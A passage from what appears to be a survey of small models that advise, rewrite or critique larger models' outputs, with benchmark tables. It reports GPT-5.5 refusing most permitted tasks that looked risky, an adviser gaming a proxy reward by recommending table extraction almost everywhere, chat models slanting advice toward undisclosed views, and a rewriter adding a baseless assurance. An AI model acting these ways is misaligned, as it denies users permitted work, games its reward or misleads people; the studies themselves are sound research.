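| Kalamang | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| Kalamang | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-4B* | 21.6 | 46.9 | 25.3 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 41.6 | 13.2 |
| MuSiQue | Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
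| MuSiQue | Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 55.9 | 9.3 |

On Kalamang, the three targets were 13 points apart on their own and less than 3 points apart with the adviser. The adviser's knowledge of the language seems to set the limit there, since a better target hardly raises the result. On MuSiQue, the targets still differ by 14 points with the adviser, so their own abilities matter more. On tax, GPT-5.2, the stronger model, gained more than the model used in training. Both started at about the same score, so GPT-5.2 may have been better at carrying out corrections, but the two gains differ by less than two tax returns.

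A strong model isn't automatically a good adviser. Polezhaev and colleagues also had Kimi K3, a much larger model, give advice without training for the job. Its advice lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score from 46.6% to 41.1%. When Kimi K3 was advised by another copy of itself, its score fell from 38.6% to 30.2%. With advice from the trained 4-billion-weight model, its score rose from 38.6% to 51.0%.

An adviser's benefit also does not always carry over to new tasks. When the agents had to search Wikipedia instead of 20 supplied passages, the three new targets gained between 0.8 and 6.2 points. On DeepDive, a set of web research questions, the adviser trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score from 48.8% to 44.5%. A version trained with Wikipedia searches kept the score close to the original 48.8%, at 49.8%.

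### Plans the target can follow

Lingam and colleagues designed their training method, ExecTune, to raise executability. For a request s and a plan z, they write q(s, z) for the probability that the target executes the plan well, for example by producing code that passes its tests. Executability is the average over the plans that the guide might write:

α(s) = Σ_z π_guide(z | s) · q(s, z)

In the earlier example of an adviser whose maths hints were sound 60% of the time, α would be 0.66.

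Lingam and colleagues compare the pair with a strong teacher model that does the whole task itself. Let V be the expected total reward, H the number of steps and Rmax the largest reward for one step. Their bound is:

V_teacher − V_pair ≤ 2 · H · Rmax · E[1 − α]

E is the average over the situations the teacher would meet. For a single question worth one point, H and Rmax are both 1. If α averages 0.9, the pair's accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the teacher's, so if the teacher scores 95%, the pair scores at least 75%. If α averages 0.5 or less, the bound allows a gap of 100 percentage points or more, so it guarantees nothing.

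The proof assumes that whenever the target executes a plan well, it behaves exactly as the teacher would. The pair then acts like the teacher a fraction α of the time, so its behavior can differ from the teacher's by at most 1 − α at any step.

This assumption is hard to defend. If good execution means a right answer, the target is right every time it executes well, whereas real teachers sometimes make mistakes. α is then also just the pair's accuracy, and the bound is trivial, because no teacher can beat the pair by more than the pair's error rate. If good execution means something looser, such as following the plan faithfully, a weak target can still make mistakes the teacher wouldn't. Code that passes its tests may also contain a security hole that the teacher would have avoided, so matching the teacher's test results doesn't guarantee matching its alignment.

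The formula also understates the possible loss on long tasks. Consider ten steps worth one point each, where a single wrong step forfeits that point and all later ones. A teacher that never errs gets 10. A pair that acts like the teacher 90% of the time at each step, and errs otherwise, averages 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.9. The pair therefore loses 4.1 points, but the formula puts the loss at no more than 2. In the worst case the loss grows with the square of the number of steps, because an early mistake can ruin every later step. Lingam and colleagues tested only single-step tasks, so this problem doesn't affect their measurements.

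Executability is still a useful idea, but a low value doesn't show whether the guide writes bad plans or the target fails to carry out good ones.

The guide in these experiments was Qwen3-1.7B. In the first stage of training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each problem with its solution and wrote a plan. The target tried the plan, and Sonnet revised it if the attempt failed. The guide then learned to imitate the plans that worked. One success is weak evidence that a plan is reliable, since a plan that works half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single trial. Requiring five successes in a row would lower that chance to about 3%.

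The second stage is reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = F · (R + β + γJ − κD)

F is 1 if the plan is in the required format and 0 otherwise, and R is the reward for the target's output. J is another language model's rating of the plan, which drops to zero if the plan gives away the final answer. D is how much worse the target did with the plan than without it. The penalty on D directly discourages plans that spoil answers the target would have got right. The constants β, γ and κ set how much each part counts.

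The target was Claude 3.5 Haiku for GSM8K and Claude 3 Haiku for two sets of programming problems, KodCode and HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 73.39 | 47.47 | 71.39 |
| Target alone | 70.89 | 68.69 | 73.17 |
| With untrained guide | 73.46 | 72.56 | 79.27 |
| Guide trained on Sonnet's plans only | 81.05 | 76.73 | 84.15 |
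| Guide trained by Asawa and colleagues' method | 84.61 | 79.29 | 79.88 |
| Guide trained with ExecTune | 93.56 | 84.00 | 91.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.90 | 83.33 | 84.15 |

The most impressive gain is on GSM8K, from 70.89% to 93.56%, though the guide wasn't the weaker model there. It scored 73.39% on its own, better than the target, and with an untrained guide the pair scored almost the same as the guide alone. KodCode is a fairer test of whether a weak model can steer a strong one, because the guide solved only 47% of the problems and the target 69%. Even there, an untrained guide added 4 points and a trained one added 15.

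### Where the gains come from

Part of ExecTune's gain comes from training on plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model that could see the solutions. On GSM8K, training on those plans alone added 7.6 points to the untrained guide's result, reward training alone added 11.2, and the full method added 20.1. Neither the plans nor the reward explains the whole gain, and the full method isn't a simple sum of the two because it also included the plan ratings and the penalty for doing harm.

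Lingam and colleagues don't report how well the trained guide solves the problems by itself. If the guide could reach 93% alone, the target might be adding nothing. The rating drops to zero for plans that give away the final answer, but a plan for a school maths problem can spell out every calculation except the last. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on a short task without tools, the best adviser may be one that solves the task itself and tells the target to copy the solution. They trained on tasks that require searching or acting over several steps.

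Reward training only works if the reward reflects what the target does. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes an attempt to save money by scoring an adviser on how closely its advice matched a teacher's. The reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74, but the target's answers did not improve. The adviser had learned to recommend extracting tables for almost every question, because that recommendation earned about two thirds of the credit for choosing a method.

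*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why sensible advice can be useless. Suppose an agent searches for flights well but guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. Advice to look up the number would fix that mistake. More detailed advice about searching might be just as sensible, but it would not help because the agent already searches well.

Learning from such redundant corrections can even do harm. In a simplified model of training, the adviser chooses between a useful piece of advice and a less useful one. Corrections from failures that advice could have prevented train it to pick the useful one 80% of the time. Corrections from failures that no advice could have prevented train it to pick each one half the time. The corresponding log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of picking the useful advice, are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and 0. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues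 prove that the adviser settles where its log-odds equal the average of these two values, weighted by each kind's share of the corrections at that point. If the shares are equal, the average is 0.69 and the adviser picks the useful advice 67% of the time. If only a fifth of the corrections come from unpreventable failures, it does so 75% of the time. As the adviser improves, preventable failures become rarer, so a larger share of the corrections is uninformative.

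AdviSD therefore skips corrections where the original advice seems to have made little difference. It estimates this from how much the advice changes the adviser's own prediction of what the target would write. With 8-billion-parameter advisers for Gemini and Claude models, the method scored 4.2 to 6.4 points higher than reward training alone on a test of tool use. It also did better than keeping the same number of randomly chosen corrections. The adviser can also decline to give advice, to avoid interfering when the target is doing well.

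Before training, small advisers help little. They lowered scores on tax, made no difference on Kalamang and added just 2.6 points on GSM8K. Most of the gain comes from what they learn in training about the answers, the users or the target's habits. If the target already has that knowledge, training the adviser can't help much. Asawa and colleagues found no significant improvement on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when they trained a 7-billion-weight adviser for GPT-4o mini.

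When developers can change the target's weights, they may do better to train it directly. On Kalamang, a 3-billion-weight adviser raised the open model Qwen2.5 7B's score from 31.2 to 39.0, but training Qwen directly raised it to 42.4. An adviser can also add to the gains from direct training. Polezhaev and colleagues trained their MuSiQue agent until it stopped improving, at 49.7%, and then trained an adviser for it. The pair reached 63.6%, so the agent could still improve with help when further training alone no longer raised its score.

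### Opinions in the advice

Training on results discourages advice that leads to wrong answers, but many decisions have no right answer. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues put 220 such questions to six models in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026). The questions ranged from moral dilemmas and public policy to software choices, such as whether a small team should use REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. Each model first had to pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, it argued for an assigned side and helped a simulated user who leaned one way think the question through.

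All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength, but when they helped the user think, their replies reflected the side they favoured. They criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of all the critical replies, 85% didn't disclose that the model had its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies and Grok 4.6 in 1%. On public policy, Grok leaned towards its own side, while Sonnet usually gave no verdict and GPT-5.6 Terra mostly followed the user.

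In the three models with open weights, Pradhan and colleagues could tell which side the model favoured from its internal activity before it replied. They then altered that activity to push against that side. Qwen3.8-27B's replies moved from an average of 1.29 in favour of its side to 1.76 against it, on a scale from 4 in favour to 4 against. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse Glimmer's barely moved on the moral questions. So in at least two models, the model's leaning shaped its advice and wasn't just correlated with it.

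The study measures the slant in the advice, but no second model acts on that advice. Every simulated user also stated a leaning, whereas an adviser model paired with another is often given a task that states none. The models tested were general chat models, not small ones trained to advise a particular target.

There is some evidence that a target would follow slanted advice. In the test of hidden preferences, GPT-4o mini wrote reviews of almost exactly the length the adviser recommended. Suppose an adviser recommends REST in 90% of cases and the target follows its advice 80% of the time. The pair then chooses REST in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, even if the target alone would choose both options equally often. If the finished program passes its tests either way, a reward based on the tests won't correct this bias.

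The reward can also bias the adviser. In the reading-level test, GPT-5 mini judged whether each review suited its user, so the adviser learned to match GPT-5 mini's ratings of what suits a college professor. Attaching one adviser to many targets could spread the same bias to all of them. Researchers could measure this directly by giving one target advice from two advisers that favor opposite sides, then comparing its decisions with those it makes alone.

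## A small model that rewrites a larger model's answers

A rewriter produces the final text, so the target model cannot correct the rewriter's mistakes, whereas an adviser's mistakes reach the user only if the target acts on them.

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the form of this method that later systems build on. Its rewriter has 2, 7 or 13 billion weights and takes the question and the target's answer as input. Once trained, it can rewrite the answers of any target, including one that only its owner can retrain. Vernikos and colleagues had already paired a small model with a large one in 2023, but their small model worked from several of the large model's answers.

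### Learning to copy, then to correct

Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 questions and had models with 7 to 33 billion weights answer them. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to remove harmful content, add no new information and change as little as possible. Answers that already met the standards stayed unchanged. This produced 50,000 examples, each with a question x, an original answer d and a corrected answer y.

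Training makes the rewriter more likely to produce y after reading x and d. The pair's total probability of producing y is a sum over all the drafts the target might write, so it is at least as large as the contribution from this one draft. Taking logarithms gives:

−ln π(y | x) ≤ −ln π_steer(y | x, d) − ln π_target(d | x)

The last term doesn't depend on the rewriter, so training the rewriter lowers an upper bound on the pair's loss. But the bound is loose. If a draft has 100 tokens and the target gave each a probability of one half, the last term is about 69 even for a rewriter that reproduces the correction perfectly, so evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

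The rewriter first learns to copy the original answers, then trains on corrected ones. Ji and colleagues tried using 2% to 50% of the training data for this warm-up. The warm-up improved the final results, but they couldn't determine how much data was best.

They argue that correcting an answer is easier than producing one. The target has already answered the question, so the rewriter can be trained to adjust the answer to what people want, and a small model is enough for that. This is plausible because the rewriter can copy what the target got right. A small model might write a certain correct proof on its own once in a million attempts, but reproduce it 95% of the time when given the proof. The pair is then almost as likely to produce the proof as the target is alone.

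Ji and colleagues also found a pattern in the rewriter's internal activity that affects how much it edits. Weakening the pattern made the rewriter copy the draft, and strengthening it made the rewriter change more, roughly in proportion.

However, the argument is incomplete, because the rewriter has to decide whether to leave a proof alone, and it may be able to copy the proof without being able to tell whether it is right.

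### Weak targets gain more

The scores in *Aligner* are easy to misread. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each rewritten answer with the original, and the score is:

score = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

A harmlessness score of 47% means that wins outnumbered losses by 47 in every 100 questions, not that harmful answers fell by 47%.

The table covers three of the eleven targets on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of questions designed to draw out harmful answers. Ji and colleagues used 700 questions from each.

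| Target | Rewriter | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: harmless | HarmfulQA: helpful | HarmfulQA: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 2B | 5.8 | 45.0 | 22.6 | 65.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | 34.9 | 47.0 | 38.2 | 70.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | 13B | 8.5 | 53.4 | 3.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 2B | 17.8 | 5.5 | 21.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 7B | 5.2 | 2.4 | −6.6 | 4.1 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 13B | 10.6 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
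| GPT-4 | 2B | 8.0 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4 | 7B | 18.6 | 25.8 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 | 13B | 33.9 | 25.1 | 25.1 | 20.1 |

The 7B rewriter made answers from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, much less harmful. It barely changed the harmlessness of answers from Llama2-70B-Chat, which had already been through several stages of safety training, and it made that model's answers to HarmfulQA questions less helpful on balance.

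This contrast exists partly because a rewriter can't repair harm that isn't there. The rewriter may also have damaged some answers, offsetting some of its repairs. On 700 questions, 2.4% is 17 more wins than losses. That could be 20 wins against 3 losses, or 60 against 43, and the second result might well be luck.

*Aligner* also gives two averages, from different test sets, for how much the 7B rewriter improves helpfulness. The 68.9% figure is the mean of 82.5% on a set of emotional conversations and 55.2% on a set of dialogues to summarise, so it depends heavily on how sympathetic the replies sound. The 21.9% figure is the mean for BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, and is the better guide to difficult requests.

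### What a larger rewriter adds

A larger rewriter does only slightly better, which suggests that the rewriter's general ability doesn't set the limit. Averaged over all eleven targets and the two sets of harmful questions, the harmlessness scores are about 22%, 24% and 26% for the 2B, 7B and 13B rewriters. For helpfulness they are 18%, 22% and 20%. The 13B rewriter has more than six times as many weights as the 2B one, but scores only four points higher on harmlessness and two points higher on helpfulness.

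Size mattered more for summaries, where the average rose from 36% to 55% and then 60% as the rewriter got larger. A summary can be wrong about what someone said, so the rewriter has to understand the dialogue. Size may not explain all of the difference, because the 2B rewriter comes from Google's Gemma family and the other two from Meta's Llama 2.

With GPT-4 as the target, the largest rewriter improved helpfulness the most and harmlessness the least. With Llama2-70B-Chat as the target, the 2B rewriter did better than the 7B one on all four measures. A developer with a safe, strong target would have gained little from using a larger rewriter of this kind.

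### What the corrections taught

All three sizes learned from corrections by the same people and models, which may explain why their results were so close. According to Ji and colleagues, Llama2-70B-Chat's answers were already safer on average than the corrections in the training data. A rewriter trained to bring bad answers up to the standard of those corrections has no examples of how to improve answers that already exceed it.

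This explanation fits GPT-4 less well. GPT-4 wrote more of the corrections than any other source, yet the rewriters raised its harmlessness scores by 20 to 29%. One reason is that GPT-4 had explicit rules to apply when it wrote corrections, but not when it answered the questions itself. Another is that it often refused in a single sentence. When someone asked for brothels in Tokyo that admit foreigners, GPT-4 said it couldn't help. The 13B rewriter turned this into a paragraph that also refused, but warned about sex with minors, which the user hadn't mentioned, and suggested local events as a way to meet people. A judge may rate the paragraph as more harmless, although neither version gives the user anything dangerous.

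GPT-4 could also improve its own answers. When Ji and colleagues asked it to criticise and revise them, it scored 26.6% on helpfulness, compared with 17.5% for the 7B rewriter. The rewriter did better on harmlessness, with 26.9% against 15.3%. Training on thousands of corrections evidently taught the small model a standard of caution that GPT-4 didn't apply unprompted, but it didn't give the small model GPT-4's ability to write a more useful answer.

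### Copying what it doesn't understand

A small rewriter can usually do no better on facts and mathematics than leave a stronger model's answers alone. The 7B rewriter improved GPT-4's results on the MATH competition problems by only 0.11%, compared with 9.44% for Alpaca-7B's. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, all three sizes of rewriter reduced GPT-4's reliability by 0.2 to 1.2%.

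Even this requires accurate copying. A rewriter that copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time will reproduce a 1,000-token answer exactly only about 90% of the time. An error that would hardly matter in a letter of condolence can ruin a calculation if it changes a digit. If the target model gets 90% of problems right and the rewriter repairs 2% of the wrong answers, the rewriter lowers overall accuracy when it spoils more than about one in 450 right answers. Ji and colleagues also trained their rewriters on at most 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for many of the reports and programs that people now request.

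*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) measures how often rewriters leave harmless answers alone. It counts an answer as changed if its wording overlaps too little with the original. A 7B rewriter that uses Aligner's prompt changed most of the harmful answers in one test set, but about half of the answers it changed were harmless. The paper's figures imply that it changed 16% to 22% of all the harmless answers, depending on the measure of overlap. Another 7B rewriter, ethical-aligner, changed about 98%. New wording isn't necessarily worse, but a rewriter that changes this many harmless answers is clearly not copying whenever it could.

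A system can avoid the problem by not asking the rewriter to copy. Azmat and colleagues' own 2B model first decides whether an answer is harmful and corrects it only if so. The target's other answers can go to the user unchanged, so the limit is how well the small model recognises harm. It flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless answers but missed 22% of the harmful ones.

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate small model with small sets of extra weights added to the answering model. One set classifies the harm, and others correct each kind. If the system detects no harm, it can return the original answer. The corrector therefore has the answering model's abilities, but developers need access to that model's weights, which Aligner was meant to avoid. The tested models had only 2 to 12 billion weights.

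### A house style

Rewriters also have tendencies that they apply to every target. On average, rewriting made Claude 2's answers more than three times as long and GPT-4's 61% longer, but made Llama2-70B-Chat's 26% shorter. Because short answers grew and long ones shrank, the rewriter seems to push all answers towards a typical length.

Ji and colleagues point out that many rewritten answers were no longer than the originals, so a preference for length can't explain all the gains. In a community test on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that can adjust its scores for length, the 2B rewriter raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. This result is probably the best evidence for their claim that small rewriters can steer powerful models.

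But a judge can prefer a rewrite that is less careful than the original answer. When one user said they had built a shelf from odd parts, Llama2-70B-Chat congratulated them and offered to help with any concerns about stability or durability. The 13B rewriter copied the congratulations word for word, but replaced the offer with an unfounded assurance, "I'm sure your shelf will be sturdy and functional", and a long, rambling promise of support. On the emotional conversations, this rewriter scored 94.6% with Llama2-70B-Chat.

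The claim holds for tone, caution and how fully an answer is explained, where a small model can learn what judges like. The results don't show that a small model can correct a stronger model's knowledge or reasoning.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) aims to make more use of the target's abilities. The target writes one sentence, the rewriter copies or corrects it, and the target continues from the result. If the rewriter fixes a wrong step early in a calculation, the target can work out the rest. The rewriter needs to handle only one sentence at a time, but the target must be able to continue from text that another model has altered.

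On mathematics, correcting one sentence at a time does seem to make the result depend less on the rewriter. After 15 corrections, an 8B rewriter had raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points and a 70B rewriter by 3.6, a difference of less than one problem on the 700-problem test. A 2B rewriter that corrected single sentences matched a 70B one that rewrote whole answers. The rewriter's size still mattered with the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct, where an 8B rewriter added 11.3 points and a 2B one added 6.1.

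The evidence on harmlessness is much weaker. Lou and colleagues report that a 2B rewriter improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 41.2% and its harmlessness by 36.0%, using the same kind of net score as before. Both figures come from round 7 of a test that adds another corrected sentence each round. The harmlessness score was negative in six of the seven earlier rounds, falling as low as −32.7%. Shorter answers in those rounds may partly explain the low scores, and Lou and colleagues also blame an unstable evaluation. By round 10, harmlessness was still 22.2%, but helpfulness had fallen to 9.9% because the answers had become too wordy.

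Lou and colleagues compare these results with 21.3% and 7.2% for the original Aligner. Those numbers are identical to the 2B rewriter's HarmfulQA scores in the table above, but their paper describes a different test set, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same questions.

### Rewriters behind newer models

Apparently no one has published a test of a small model rewriting finished answers from the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from agents, which often write a short "thought" before each action. A rewriter can edit the thought, and the target reads the new version before choosing its action. This is closer to advice than to rewriting an answer, because the target still applies its own skill after the rewriter's edit.

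Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, trained thought rewriters in Aligner's two stages, first to copy and then to correct. On a test with simulated tools, GPT-4.1 acted safely in 43.1% of cases on its own, 93.1% with a 1.5B rewriter and 95.2% with a 7B one. Its helpfulness rate fell from 24.3% to 21.5% with the smaller rewriter and 18.8% with the larger, so the larger one made it slightly safer but less helpful. Claude Sonnet 4 became both safer and more helpful. Copying remains important in this line of work. *MirrorGuard* (2026), another thought rewriter, is explicitly instructed to repeat a safe thought verbatim.

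*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent targets on pairs of tasks. One task in each pair looks risky but is permitted, and the other looks routine but involves a forbidden action. The table gives the percentage of permitted tasks the agent completed and the percentage of forbidden tasks it handled safely.

| Thought rewriter | GPT-5.5: permitted | GPT-5.5: forbidden | Gemini 3.5 Flash: permitted | Gemini 3.5 Flash: forbidden |
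|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 99.5 | 36.6 | 91.2 |
| Untrained 14B | 46.7 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 89.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues' 7B | 32.6 | 99.7 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| Trained 14B | 57.8 | 99.5 | 58.9 | 95.9 |

GPT-5.5 is surely more capable than any of these rewriters, but it refused most of the permitted tasks that looked risky. The 14B rewriter, trained on examples of needless refusals as well as unsafe thoughts, doubled the number of permitted tasks that GPT-5.5 completed. Jiang and colleagues' rewriter, whose training concentrated on unsafe thoughts, hardly helped. The two rewriters also differ in size, but the untrained 14B model made GPT-5.5 less safe, so size alone can't explain the result.

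The trained rewriter also lowered GPT-5.5's overall safety score, from 99.4% to 95.5%, when Yang and colleagues included openly harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones. The score on the disguised forbidden tasks hadn't changed, so the new unsafe actions must have come from the other kinds of task.

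## Weak critics and strong revisers

Unlike a rewriter, a critic leaves the final text to the target. With d for the target's draft, c for the critic's comment and y for the final answer, the pair's formula is:

π(y | x) = Σ_d Σ_c π_target(d | x) · π_steer(c | x, d) · π_target(y | x, d, c)

The target appears twice in this formula. It can ignore a bad comment, but it can also change a correct answer because of one.

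### Why a hint might be enough

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticizing a draft is easier for a weak model than solving the problem or judging an answer. A critique may be useful even if it only points out that the draft ignores a condition or that the reasoning is incomplete, so the critic doesn't have to know the right answer or find every error. A critic that can't solve a geometry problem may still notice that the draft gives a negative length, and a target that knows enough geometry can then correct the solution.

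The argument assumes that the target has knowledge it failed to use, and that the critic doesn't mislead it. To avoid misleading the target, the critic has to do some of the judging that critics supposedly don't have to do. A critic that suggests changes to every draft will also suggest changes to correct ones, and a strong target has more correct drafts that revision could make wrong.

### Testing weak critics on frozen targets

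Jin and colleagues tested two pairs of models without changing any weights. In one pair, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion weights) criticised Phi-4 (14 billion). In the other, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B, and both Qwen models could reason at length before answering. They ran up to 16 independent chains of draft, critique and revision per question and measured pass@k on the revised answers.

On 60 AIME problems, the Qwen critic alone solved 40.0% at the first attempt and the Qwen target solved 71.67%. With the critic's comments, the target solved 75.0%, or 45 problems instead of 43. That difference could easily disappear if someone repeated the experiment.

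The table gives the Phi models' percentages on two benchmarks, for one chain and for 16. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count.

| Critique | GPQA: pass@1 | GPQA: pass@16 | IFEval: pass@1 | IFEval: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers only) | 50.51 | 83.84 | 61.61 | 77.82 |
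| Written for each draft | 51.99 | 90.40 | 72.11 | 90.76 |
| Best | 51.52 | 92.42 | 73.81 | 90.94 |
| Random | 51.99 | 87.37 | 71.29 | 88.54 |
| Worst | 51.52 | 83.33 | 68.29 | 87.99 |

On GPQA, the gain at pass@1 is about three questions. The gain at pass@16 is larger, but pass@16 is a poor measure for multiple-choice questions. With four options, 16 random guesses would include the right one about 99% of the time. Comments that only make the target change its answer more often can therefore raise pass@16 without making any single answer more reliable.

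IFEval shows a clear gain of 10.5 points at pass@1. Jin and colleagues use IFEval as their test of alignment, but following format instructions is a small part of alignment, and the test doesn't cover honesty or harm.

The comparison also gives the pair more compute, because each chain contains two answers from the target. Eight chains use as many target answers as 16 independent attempts, plus the critiques. With the number of target answers matched, the critic still helps on IFEval (88.05% against 77.82%) and slightly on GPQA (86.36% against 83.84%), but not on AIME (85.00% against 86.67%).

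### The comment or the second attempt

The last three rows of the table help separate the effect of a comment's content from the benefit of trying again. For each question, Jin and colleagues picked one critique from the available chains and gave it to the target with every draft. The "best" critique came from a chain in which a wrong draft became right, and the "worst" from one in which a right draft became wrong, if such chains existed.

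On IFEval, revisions scored 87.99% at pass@16 even with the worst critiques, compared with 77.82% for first answers. That gain was nearly four fifths of the gain from ordinary critiques, so most of the improvement seems to come from a second look at the instructions, which any comment would prompt. On GPQA, the content of the critiques mattered. Revisions scored 92.42% with the best critiques but 83.33% with the worst, slightly below the 83.84% for first answers.

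Two details weaken these comparisons. Many questions may have had no chain with a harmful critique, so some of the "worst" critiques were probably ordinary ones. Also, pass@1 has only one chain and therefore one critique to pick, so the best, random and worst results should agree apart from chance. They do on GPQA, but on IFEval they range from 68.29% to 73.81%, an unexplained gap that is wider than the one between best and worst at pass@16.

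The experiment also lacks the controls that would settle the matter. Jin and colleagues didn't have the target revise without any critique, or criticise its own draft with the same amount of computing. If the target's own comments worked as well as the weak critic's, the critic would be adding nothing.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports several such controls on a creative writing test. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts each time, and only the comments differed. The drafts scored 72.33 on average.

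| Comment | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's comment on a different draft | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion weights | 1.49 |
| Trained critic with 8 billion weights | 2.78 |

A second attempt alone gave about two thirds of the gain from the large untrained critic and a third of the gain from the trained one. The trained critic's comments helped only with the drafts they described, so their content must have mattered. *CritICL* (2026), which gives a strong model critiques of a weaker model's typical mistakes, likewise found that generic critiques and deliberately mismatched ones helped less.

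But Kim and colleagues' critic was as large as its target. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of a weak critic with a strong target. Its critic, based on the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, commented on programs written by GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all their tests after one round of revision.

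| | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder alone | 7.88 | 30.54 | 77.83 |
| GPT-4o alone | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| GPT-4o with its own critiques | 20.97 | 34.82 | 77.41 |
| GPT-4o with untrained Qwen critic | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 |
| GPT-4o with trained Qwen critic | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 |

Qwen is much weaker than GPT-4o only on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. There, the untrained critic made GPT-4o's results slightly worse, leading it to repair 3.52% of all programs and break 3.88%. The broken programs were almost a fifth of those GPT-4o had originally got right. With the trained critic, GPT-4o repaired 4.97% and broke 2.55%. After five rounds with that critic, 25.45% of its programs were correct, compared with 20.61% when it criticised itself.

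This is good evidence that a weak critic can help a stronger target, but only after training and on only one of the three tests. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with its own comments or the untrained critic's than with the trained critic's.

Xie and colleagues also tried untrained critics of three sizes that could see how the programs had run. They conclude that critics less capable than their targets typically do harm, but their results are mixed. With a 7B critic, a 14B target got 9% worse and a 32B target stayed the same. With a 14B critic, the 32B target got 30% better. These percentages look like changes of one to five problems, which is too few to support a general rule.

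### Right about the error, useless to the reviser

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *RefCritic* that a critic may not help more as it gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They had a 32-billion-weight model write critiques of mathematical solutions and kept about 10,000 whose verdicts were correct. They trained two 14-billion-weight models to imitate these critiques. Each then criticised answers to the 2025 AIME problems written by the model it had been trained from.

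| Target and critic | Critic's verdicts correct | Target's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no critic | – | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, own critiques | 51.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained critic | 80.6 | 15.0 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, no critic | – | 49.2 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, own critiques | 71.5 | 52.1 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, trained critic | 78.9 | 51.4 |

For Qwen, verdict accuracy rose by 29 points and the target's accuracy by half a point. Qwen got only 14.4% of the problems right, so if the critic judged a typical sample of its answers, calling every one wrong would have scored 85.6%, more than the critic's 80.6%. The result for R1-Qwen, a model trained to reason at length, is more informative because it got about half the problems right. Its critic's verdicts were therefore well above chance, yet they helped less than R1-Qwen's own less accurate critiques.

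Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found that many contained the right verdict but shallow or mistaken reasoning. In others, the error was correctly located, but with only vague advice or a restatement of the problem.

Xie and colleagues saw the same gap with programs. They first trained a critic to imitate critiques written with knowledge of the test results. This raised its verdict score, which combines its results on working and failing programs, from 61.2 to 68.6. But with Qwen2.5-Coder as the target, the critic raised CodeContests results only from 7.88% to 8.36%, the same gain as from the target's own critiques. When revising with this critic's comments, the target broke about 38% of its working programs. Further training the critic on the results of revision cut that to 11% and raised the CodeContests result to 11.76%, while the verdict score rose only to 69.1.

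*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that rules out errors in judging answers by using the answer key to identify wrong ones. The target got up to ten attempts at each problem. In one version, it was told only that its answer was wrong. In another, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and any available solution, explained the mistake, and the researchers masked the final answer if it appeared. On 30 AIME problems, Llama-4-Maverick solved 14 without explanations and 22 with them. Since both versions used the answer key, the eight extra problems show how much the explanations helped.

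A verdict helps the target decide whether to change its answer, but not what to change. A target that made a mistake because it lacked an idea will often make another mistake when it revises.

### Rewarding critics for better revisions

Tang and colleagues' remedy was reinforcement learning with a reward for both jobs:

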